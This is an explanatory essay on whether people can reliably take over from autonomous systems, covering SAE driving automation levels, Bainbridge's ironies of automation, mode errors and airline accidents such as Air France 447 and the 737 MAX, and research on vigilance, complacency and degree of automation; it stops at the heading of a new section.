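# Can humans be relied on to take over from autonomous systems, and how intelligent must the systems be?

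## What does it mean to rely on a human to take over?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that performs a task for long stretches without a person controlling it. An autopilot holds an aircraft on course, a control computer keeps a chemical plant within its limits, and a driving system steers a car along a motorway. AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model, use software tools to carry out many steps with little or no human direction between them. All of these sometimes fail or meet conditions their designers did not plan for, and the usual remedy is for a person to step in. *Takeover* means a person assumes control of a task that an automated system was performing. The *fallback* is the person or system that must make the situation safe when the automated system cannot go on. Many autonomous systems are considered safe only because a human is the designated fallback.

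Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, describe relying on a human to take over as using the human as a safety function. They grant that this can work and has a long history. But engineers have to argue that a safety function is reliable, as they would for a valve or a brake, and people discussing autonomous systems often skip that argument when the function is a person. They give "It's ok, the operator will prevent that" as an example of a false cure for every hazard.

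Critics of relying on a human to take over argue that nobody may simply assume a person will be able to do so when the system fails, and that the system must therefore be intelligent enough to reach safety by itself.

Even if people are poor at taking over from autonomous systems, it takes a further argument to show that the systems must be more intelligent. A plant might be able to shut itself down with a simple trip switch that involves no intelligence. A company might keep its vehicles off the roads where they get into trouble, leave a person at the controls throughout, or decide not to build the system. More intelligence isn't always safer, either. Alexander and colleagues point out that the people around a machine have to predict what it will do, so a system can be too clever and flexible to be safe. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman blamed automation of intermediate intelligence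 for much of the trouble.

Removing the human also removes their judgement. Alexander and colleagues stress that operators do much more than follow procedures, because real procedures have gaps that somebody must fill with interpretation and judgement. They thought the AI of the late 2000s was nowhere near able to do that. That assessment is dated, but a designer who removes the human must still show either that something else supplies the judgement or that the task no longer needs it.

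### Who watches and who is the fallback: the driving levels

The most widely used terms for dividing work between person and machine come from cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). Across Levels 2, 3 and 4, responsibility for the fallback, which is the response when the automation can't continue driving, shifts from the person to the system.

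The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which a system is meant to work. The *minimal risk condition* is a stable state, usually a stop in a suitable place, that a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver, immediately |
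| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person, usually in the driver's seat, after a takeover request or an obvious vehicle fault |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System, which reaches a minimal risk condition by itself |

A *takeover request* is the system's signal that a person must take control. At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must remain able to respond to that signal. SAE International calls this being "receptive" and distinguishes it from monitoring, since a person can hear a telephone ring without watching it. After the request, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The *time budget* is the time between the request and the moment when the system can no longer handle the situation. Whether it is long enough depends on how quickly drivers take over, which researchers have measured extensively.

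A Level 4 system has to manage its own fallback every time. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself when there is a clear shoulder, but it remains Level 3 if it depends on the driver when there isn't one. Some vehicles also brake to a stop in their lane if the driver ignores a takeover request, but SAE International treats that as damage limitation, separate from a proper fallback.

The label "Level 3" identifies who is expected to take over from the car, but not whether that person can. The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent, and SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could establish it. In SAE's own example, a person who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat of an engaged Level 3 car is still officially the "fallback-ready user". The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation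 Systems* (2026), words the levels more plainly (Level 4 is now "human driving not needed to mitigate risk") but still defines a person's role by what the design expects of them, whatever they actually do. It also carries a notice that it is not a safety standard.

Regulators still allow for human takeover. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that rules for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles will take effect in July 2027. The rules require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and specify when and how it must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

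### Four jobs that go by one name

"Human oversight" can mean at least four jobs, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the rest. A good way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

When a person must *approve each action*, the system waits if they do nothing. The delay may cause problems, but the machine does not carry on into danger, provided that waiting is safe. The main weakness is that a person can approve an action without understanding what they are approving.

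By contrast, a person who *monitors continuously* oversees a system that acts without waiting for them, so its errors go uncorrected if they do nothing. A Level 2 driver has this role and must spot mistakes without help, possibly while the system gives no sign of trouble.

Somebody who *answers takeover requests* can do other things until the signal comes. If they then do nothing, the system reaches the limit of what it can handle with nobody in charge. This role also depends on the system detecting its own limits early enough to send the signal. Even at Level 3, the person must still notice some problems without being alerted. In one of SAE International's examples, a front tyre bursts, and the driver is expected to feel the car pulling to the left and act, even without a request.

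Pressing a *stop button* takes the least skill. A passenger in a driverless car can pull an emergency lever without knowing how to drive, because the system carries out the stop. It pulls over if it can and otherwise halts in its path. If the passenger does nothing, the system carries on. A stop button helps only where stopping is safe and the machine can still perform the stop, so it would be useless in an aircraft at cruising altitude.

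These differences matter for the critics' claim because evidence that drivers take over badly tells us little about passengers with a stop lever. Even if the lever works, that isn't evidence that anyone could steer the car out of trouble.

### Five conditions for a successful takeover

For a person to assume control and bring the situation to safety, five things have to be true.

1. The person notices the problem, or something tells them about it.
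2. They understand the situation. Researchers use the term *situation awareness* for perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next.
3. They have the skill to do what the situation requires.
4. They have enough time.
5. The controls work, and the person can reach them.

The last one is partly a design choice. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal by the US road safety regulator to let manufacturers leave out the brake pedal in vehicles that have no manual driving controls. One reason is that a passenger might press a pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the driving system. In such a car nobody inside can take over, so the safety case cannot depend on it.

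Since all five conditions must hold together, their probabilities combine unkindly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each one holds on 80 per cent of the occasions when a takeover is necessary, and that they are independent of each other. Then the chance of success is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three, although no single step looks unlikely. To get 99 per cent overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time.

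Independence is a bad assumption here, though, and the way in which it is bad is slightly surprising. A person is *out of the loop* when they no longer follow the task closely enough to control it at once, and that state damages several of the conditions together. Say that a driver follows the traffic three quarters of the time, and that each step then succeeds with probability 0.95. In the remaining quarter the driver is out of the loop and each step succeeds with probability 0.35. The average for each step is still 80 per cent. But the chance of a successful takeover is now

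0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.58

The simple multiplication therefore underestimated the average success rate, and it didn't show that failures are concentrated among drivers who are out of the loop. A driver who is following the traffic succeeds about 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.5 per cent for a driver who is out of the loop. Improving a single step hardly helps the second driver. An excellent alarm that raises the chance of noticing from 35 to 95 per cent raises the chance of a successful takeover only to about 1.4 per cent.

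The proportions can also change. If long periods of reliable automation leave the driver out of the loop three quarters of the time, overall success in this toy model drops to about 20 per cent, while a manufacturer who had tested only attentive drivers would expect 77 per cent. The steps also share the same limited time, so the longer the person takes to work out what is going on, the less time is left for steering.

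### Bainbridge's argument

The toy model assumes that one state of mind can spoil several conditions at once. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why we should expect automation itself to produce that state. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Strauch (2017), in a tribute with the same main title, linked the paper's timing to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which managers, designers and regulators had called for removing operators from such systems to eliminate human error. Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge by November 2016.

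Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. This does not remove human error from the plant, because designers make errors too. It also leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not they suit a person or belong together. These tasks amount to watching the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, calling an expert or taking over.

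Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced process operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially fine timing, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. When a correction produces an odd reading, this operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the control, and the extra corrections add to their workload. They also have to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than usual.

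Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, because an operator facing an unusual fault must work out a strategy that nobody has written down. People develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute for this practice. Bainbridge noted the concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

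An operator running a plant by hand keeps in mind a set of predictions and decisions about what it is doing and what to do next. These take time to develop, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has not had that time and has to act on minimal information.

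The operator's remaining task is to monitor the system. Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance to argue that people cannot do this for long when almost nothing happens, so an alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Her deeper objection is that the computer is used because it makes decisions faster and with more information than the operator. The operator cannot check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable, which she called an impossible task. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to overrule them.

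Bainbridge traces failures of noticing, understanding, skill and time to the same cause, which is that the person stopped doing the task. Better automation makes this worse because the operator practises less. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may therefore require the most spending on training, which she called perhaps the final irony. Her paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how large these effects are or how quickly they set in. It gives a reason to expect trouble, but accident records and experiments have to confirm or limit it.

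To keep operators able to take over, Bainbridge wanted them to take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that was impossible, to practise on simulators. She admitted that a simulator cannot present a fault nobody has thought of. In an emergency, she thought the right response depended on how fast the process fails and whether it can be stopped. Shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down manually. If there is less time, thoroughly drilled responses may "buy time". For failures within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

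An automatic shutdown of this kind may need very little intelligence. The case for an intelligent system is stronger in her other example, an aircraft in flight, which cannot just switch off and must stay stable until it reaches somewhere safe.

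## Why do operators misread what an automated system is doing?

Bainbridge's plant operator takes over because something has broken, but airline crews have often not known what their automation was doing even when it was working as designed. In the 1980s manufacturers began building airliners with "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials and a flight management system can fly almost the whole route. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) quotes the researcher Earl Wiener's list of the questions pilots asked most in these cockpits: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods add the question of how the crew got into that mode.

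An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) conclude that surprises are most likely when the system acts without having just received an instruction, the operator doesn't fully understand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

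A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input. Caps Lock is a mode, and typing a password with it on by accident is a *mode error*, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. A keyboard stays in its mode until somebody presses the key. The flight management system of a Boeing 737-300 has at least five ways to change altitude, and it can also switch modes without a command from the pilot, either because the aircraft has reached a target or to keep it within safe limits. For example, if a pilot requests too steep a climb, the system drops the requested climb rate to protect the airspeed, and the aircraft climbs at a very different rate without further input from the pilot.

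Information about what the automation is doing is usually available in the cockpit, but the pilot has to collect it from several displays and work out what it implies. Some of it is easy to misread. Sarter and Woods describe an aircraft in which pilots entered either a descent rate or a descent angle through the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost alike. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 660 feet per minute, so a pilot who intended that angle but entered 2,500 feet per minute would descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

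According to Woods and Sarter, crews mostly notice such a mismatch when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started down, and seldom from the displays. One crew told Sarter and Woods that air traffic control had made them level off 2,000 feet below their planned cruising altitude, and they had not updated the altitude in the computer. The descent did not start on time, and the speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they worked out why. When they did start down, the system descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, but they had enough height to correct the problem.

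### A mode error at Bangalore

In 1990, an Airbus A320 that was flying too low crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, killing 92 people. Sarter and Woods reconstruct the mode error involved in the crash.

The aircraft was descending towards an altitude the pilot had selected. When it came within 200 feet of that altitude, the system automatically switched into altitude acquisition mode, which prepares the aircraft to level off. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. Normally, a pilot has to pull the altitude knob as well as choose a new value to start an "open descent", but during altitude acquisition, choosing the value was enough.

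In open descent, the engines go to idle and the system lowers the nose to keep the selected speed. Any altitude limits in the programmed route no longer apply. The aircraft needed an excessive rate of descent to hold its speed without power. Ten seconds before impact, the crew found out what had happened, but it was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Selecting a lower altitude was reasonable, but the system had changed mode on its own, so the action had a different effect than it would have had a few seconds earlier. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilot didn't expect a mode change and so had little reason to look at the mode display. This is their inference, and their account of the accident relies on the trade press.

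### What pilots knew about their own aircraft

To find out whether such gaps were common, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown that model in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control. The researchers filled the flight with situations that had confused pilots in their earlier studies, and in quiet moments they asked what the pilot expected the system to do.

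Fewer than 30 per cent of the pilots had any trouble with routine work, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, but the pilots handled rare situations much worse.

| Situation | Result among the 20 pilots |
| --- | --- |
| Say how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 16 left out disconnecting it, although it would push the throttles forward again |
| Predict the two main mode labels during the takeoff run | 5 expected both |
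| Leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid other traffic | 3 knew all three working methods, 7 knew none |
| Lose the radio beam that guides the descent to the runway | About half could explain the consequences |

Sarter and Woods did not time the delay precisely, but some pilots took several minutes to notice that the radio beam had failed, even though they were looking straight at the display. The display signalled the failure by removing an indicator, and people are bad at noticing when something disappears.

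The pilots only described what they would do in an aborted takeoff, and two of them suggested holding the throttles back by hand as a precaution, so the result doesn't show that 80 per cent of pilots would botch a real one. But one of the four who gave the right answer thought disconnecting the throttle was just standard procedure and didn't know what it prevented.

Sarter and Woods saw major differences between experienced pilots and newcomers on only three tasks. All 14 experienced pilots could program an intermediate descent to avoid traffic, which five of the six newcomers could not, but the study found no major difference on the aborted takeoff. Ordinary flying teaches pilots only about the situations they meet in it. They can also get by with a few familiar modes for years without noticing the gaps in their knowledge. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know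 this."

The study involved a small group of pilots on one aircraft type more than thirty years ago, flying a scenario designed to expose misunderstandings. It is good evidence that competent, experienced pilots can misunderstand their automation without realising it, but it doesn't show how often that matters on a normal flight.

### How often surprises happen on ordinary flights

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, asked 200 Dutch airline pilots about their experience of automation surprises. The pilots said they had about three a year each, and fewer than 10 per cent of these put the aircraft into an undesired state. De Boer and Hurts estimate that once every one to three years, a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, pilots using complex modes, and pilots working duty periods of over eight hours.

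A second paper on the same survey, *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), reports that the median pilot flew 28 flights a month. If pilots kept that up all year, three surprises a year would mean roughly one in every 110 flights, and an undesired aircraft state would occur on fewer than one in 1,100. Only one of the surprises in the survey led to damage, and some were trivial. One pilot reported being surprised for a fraction of a second when the aircraft turned back towards the start of an approach after a new approach was programmed, even though the reason was clear.

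In 89 per cent of cases the pilots said they had noticed the surprise themselves. This offers limited reassurance, because a survey of this kind can only collect surprises that somebody noticed. It leaves out any mode change that the crew missed and that happened to do no harm.

The pilots' explanations are harder to use. They named a system malfunction as a cause in 63 per cent of the events, and too much trust in the automation in only 12 per cent. *Models of Automation Surprise* counts the reported malfunctions as failures to understand the system, on the grounds that aircraft systems are very reliable. That may well be right for many of them, but the survey had no independent record of what the aircraft did, so some of the malfunctions may have been real.

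### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The trouble probably began when ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, according to the official findings reported in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which air meets it, is too steep for it to produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In "normal law", the A330's usual control mode, the flight computers stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. That protection is lost in "alternate law", which takes over when the computers lack reliable speed data.

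The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier, and the co-pilot in the right seat was flying. The times below come from the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, and are given in seconds from when the autopilot disconnected.

| Seconds | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect. The speed on the left display falls from about 275 to 60 knots. Control changes to alternate law. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. | The right-hand pilot says he has the controls. As the aircraft rolls right, he steers left and raises the nose. |
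| 11 | The nose rises to 11 degrees within ten seconds. | The left-hand pilot says they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law. |
| 13–20 | Fault messages appear on the central display. | He reads them out in no clear order, then says the aircraft is climbing and repeatedly asks his colleague to descend. |
| 31 | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. | The right-hand pilot has lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft is still climbing. |
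| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. | He applies full thrust and raises the nose. |
| About 61 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. | He keeps raising the nose. |
| 97 | Within seconds, the speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. | The captain returns. |
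| 117 | The engines are at 55 per cent. | Both pilots say they have no valid displays. |
| About 132 | The speed readings return, and so does the stall warning. | The right-hand pilot lowers the nose. |
| 207 | The aircraft is near 10,000 feet. | About 15 seconds later, both pilots are moving their controls at once. |
| 263 | The recording ends. | |

The takeover request came at the same moment the autopilot was lost, so the time budget was zero. The crew took over within seconds, which would be an excellent result by takeover time, the usual measure in driving research. They then had more than four minutes before impact, although they could have recovered easily only during a much shorter period. Forty-four seconds in, they had the roll under control and the angle of attack was slightly below 5 degrees. Two seconds later the stall warning began, and the pilot raised the nose again.

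The takeover failed on the second of the five conditions for success, understanding the situation. The left-hand pilot recognised that the speed readings had gone, that the control law had changed and that the aircraft was climbing, but the BEA's narrative of the flight quotes neither pilot mentioning a stall. The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. It stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, because the system was rejecting its own measurements, and it came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Anyone judging their actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The recordings cannot establish whether the pilot reasoned that way.

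A mode error could plausibly explain the nose-up inputs, because pulling back is much safer in normal law, where the computers prevent a stall. Fright or the false speed readings could explain at least the first inputs just as well. *Recovery from startle and surprise* describes startle as a reaction that can temporarily impair a pilot's performance and has contributed to several fatal losses of control.

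### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Air France crew got a warning when their autopilot disconnected. In the two 737 MAX accidents, the crews instead had to overcome an automatic system, MCAS, that kept acting and that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals. MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor indicated too steep an angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

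On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading from takeoff. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crew also got alerts that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain corrected this with the electric trim switches on his control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after each correction, and this cycle repeated more than 20 times. He then handed over to the first officer, who corrected less strongly, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

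The pilots could have stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser by cutting power to the electric trim. A crew flying the same aircraft the day before had done so and landed safely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat a false MCAS activation as a "runaway stabiliser", a fault for which they had memorised that response. But in a typical runaway the stabiliser moves continuously, whereas MCAS moved it intermittently. Pulling back on the column interrupted the automatic trim on earlier 737s but did not stop MCAS, so pilots who relied on what they knew about the older aircraft misunderstood how this one behaved.

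US certification guidance assumed that a pilot would recognise and respond to such a fault within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic. One pilot in one session is weak evidence, but it was clearly evidence against the assumption. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the fault left out the other alerts that a failed sensor would cause. The test pilots therefore had an easier diagnosis to make than the airline crews.

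The Ethiopian Airlines crew whose MAX crashed in March 2019 had more information than the crew in the first accident, because Boeing had since sent out a bulletin. They identified the right remedy and cut the electric trim, but this was about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, nearly nine times the assumed response time. By then the aircraft was out of balance, and because the engines were still at takeoff power, its speed made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The remedy no longer worked as the procedure implied. The crew appear to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

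### Are the accidents a fair sample?

Researchers study these flights because they ended in disaster, so they may reveal little about human takeover in general. If the Dutch rate held worldwide, tens of millions of airline flights a year would produce hundreds of thousands of automation surprises, and almost all of them would end in a normal landing. Woods and Sarter found that breakdowns between crews and automation usually do no harm, because skilled people catch them and an accident requires several other things to go wrong at once.

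Hindsight adds to the distortion, because a reader of the Air France timeline knows that the aircraft is stalling and the stall warning stands out. The crew had to pick it out from false speed readings, fault messages and turbulence. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how, after a failure, people blame erratic individuals for undermining a system that supposedly worked as designed. Like the accident stories, the familiar statistic that human performance contributes to 70 to 75 per cent of aviation mishaps leaves out the flights on which a person prevented a mishap.

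So we can't calculate a failure rate from the accidents. We also can't get the rate we need from the survey, because most of its surprises happened to crews with plenty of height and a working aircraft. A safety case that relies on human takeover has to show how often people succeed when the automation has failed, the indications conflict and there is little time. The accidents are relevant evidence because they show that trained crews can fail in those conditions, and how they fail.

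### Is automation itself to blame?

Sarter and Woods argue that pilots' problems with automation come from how designers fit the two together, and are not inherent in the technology. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), they also insist that losing track of modes is not simply a pilot problem. De Boer and Hurts blame the complexity of systems and interfaces. If these researchers are right, the way to fix bad takeovers may be to make the machine easier to understand rather than more intelligent.

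Designers can help operators understand an automated system by reducing the number of modes, signaling a change with a sound, or showing what the system will do next. The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest case of a design fix. Boeing changed MCAS, which automatically pushes the nose down, to compare two angle-of-attack sensors, act only once each time the angle is too high, and never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column. None of these changes requires much intelligence in the system. Had the original MCAS worked this way, the Lion Air crew would probably not have needed to work out what it was doing.

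Training is a weaker remedy. Flying's *The Final Chapter* read the Air France findings as almost entirely about crew training and expectations. Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, though the BEA concluded that they had not practised it at high altitude. An airline can add that exercise, but Bainbridge's point about faults nobody has thought of still applies. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they already had too little time to teach new systems. They also had to rely on recipes for standard tasks, which are least useful in non-standard situations.

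Better design has limits too. Airlines want many modes because different flights call for different ways of climbing, descending and saving fuel. A system that blocked mistaken commands would have to infer what the pilot meant or keep interrupting with questions. A more capable system also does more between instructions, so the crew has more to keep track of. If a person still has to take over when the system can't handle a situation, they have to understand a more complicated machine at that moment.

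## Can people watch a reliable system and stay able to run it?

Airline crews surprised by a mode change are usually still busy with the flight, but Bainbridge also worried about operators who have almost nothing to do except watch. Such a person might understand the machine well and still fail to take over because their attention has faded, they have stopped checking something that nearly always works, or they have lost track of the situation the machine was handling. Psychologists have studied these problems in separate experiments. The causes differ, so a remedy for one can make another worse.

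### Attention fades when little happens

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and it turned to the psychologist Norman Mackworth. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the test he built, in which a pointer moved around a blank dial one small step per second. The watcher had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times in each half-hour, or about once in 150 steps. In a two-hour session, people missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each of the other three. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

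*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research on how people's performance declines as they keep watch. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling operators to "remain alert at all times" is therefore a weak safety measure.

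Researchers still disagree about what declines. A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at telling a signal from an ordinary step, or more reluctant to report one when in doubt. To separate these, researchers count false alarms as well as correct detections. They call the ability to tell signals apart *sensitivity*, or d′, and calculate it as

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

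where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a watcher detects 80 per cent of signals and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary steps. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.65, or about 2.5. Now suppose that the same person looks away a quarter of the time but is otherwise unchanged. Detections drop to 60 per cent, false alarms drop to 3.75 per cent, and d′ comes out at about 2.0. The figures suggest duller senses and more caution, although the person merely wasn't looking.

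Klein and Feltmate raise this problem about the whole literature. Some early experiments found that observers only became more cautious, while others found a real loss of sensitivity. The problem matters for design because a clearer display may help someone who can't distinguish the signal, but not someone who is looking elsewhere.

The clock test is an imperfect model of supervising a plant or a car, so Mackworth's percentages don't carry over to a control room. A double jump is over in a second, whereas a failing plant usually keeps showing signs of trouble. But Mackworth's watchers had a signal every two or three minutes, far more often than good automation fails.

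### People stop checking what works

People also neglect to monitor automation when they are wide awake. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

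After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than participants using automation whose reliability changed. Both groups also had other tasks, and their attention went to the tasks that needed it. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the automation, and they detected failures very efficiently whatever its reliability, so people were evidently able to perceive the failures.

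This is often a sensible way to divide one's time, so "complacency" is a slightly unfair word for it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

The two lines of research have conflicting implications for design. An operator with nothing else to do is at risk of the vigilance decrement. An extra task may keep the operator awake, but it also competes with monitoring, and that competition produced the complacency in the experiment.

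### Watching is a poor substitute for deciding

A person can look at the right display the whole time and still be slow to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had participants make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. There were five conditions:

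- The participant decided without help.
- The system made recommendations.
- The system acted if the participant agreed.
- The system acted unless the participant objected.
- The system decided alone.

Then the system failed and the participants had to decide for themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Participants in the automated conditions had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not detect this loss of understanding.

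Automation can also free people to think. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, interrupted 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, the share of thoughts about the wider flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29 to 56 per cent. But when everything was going to plan, 21 per cent of the pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7 per cent when something was going wrong.

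### More automation, worse takeovers?

If passivity is the problem, then the more a machine does, the worse people should perform after it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

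They divided automation into four stages. Medical equipment, for example, can draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or carry it out. A system counts as more automated if it covers later stages or does more within a stage.

For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the result. A value of +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation, and −1 means it got worse with every step.

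| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only informs the person with automation that selects the action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The proposed explanation, which agrees with Endsley and Kiris, is that people who still choose the action keep up with the situation.

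The −0.90 correlation is based on narrow evidence, though. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. The correlations were also calculated only from whether each difference was statistically significant, so they don't measure how many seconds people lost or how many more mistakes they made. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

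### The nuclear control-room experiments

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that these results applied to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested licensed nuclear crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator, with varying degrees of automation, starting from none. More automation did not harm the crews' performance when something failed, and their situation awareness rose with it, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

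*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes another such result, from an earlier experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or performance during failures. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and were free to ignore the system. In an exploratory study from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers found 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they were in the loop. After experts reviewed the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

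Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the study of licensed crews:

- A valve in the plant failed, while the automated procedure system went on working. A good assistant could well help a crew to deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness questionnaire asked which plant measurements were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. They reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation.
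- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

The objection about the valve is weaker than it looks, because real operators often deal with faults in the equipment under the automation. The small number of crews is a more serious limitation. Every scenario also involved a valve that stayed open, so after the first scenario the crews had reason to expect trouble. They were working through a procedure together, which kept them much busier than someone watching a car steer itself.

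The control-room studies are a good reason to check whether results from students hold for trained crews. They don't show that trained crews are immune, and we can learn very little from them about a lone driver on a motorway.

### Which skills fade

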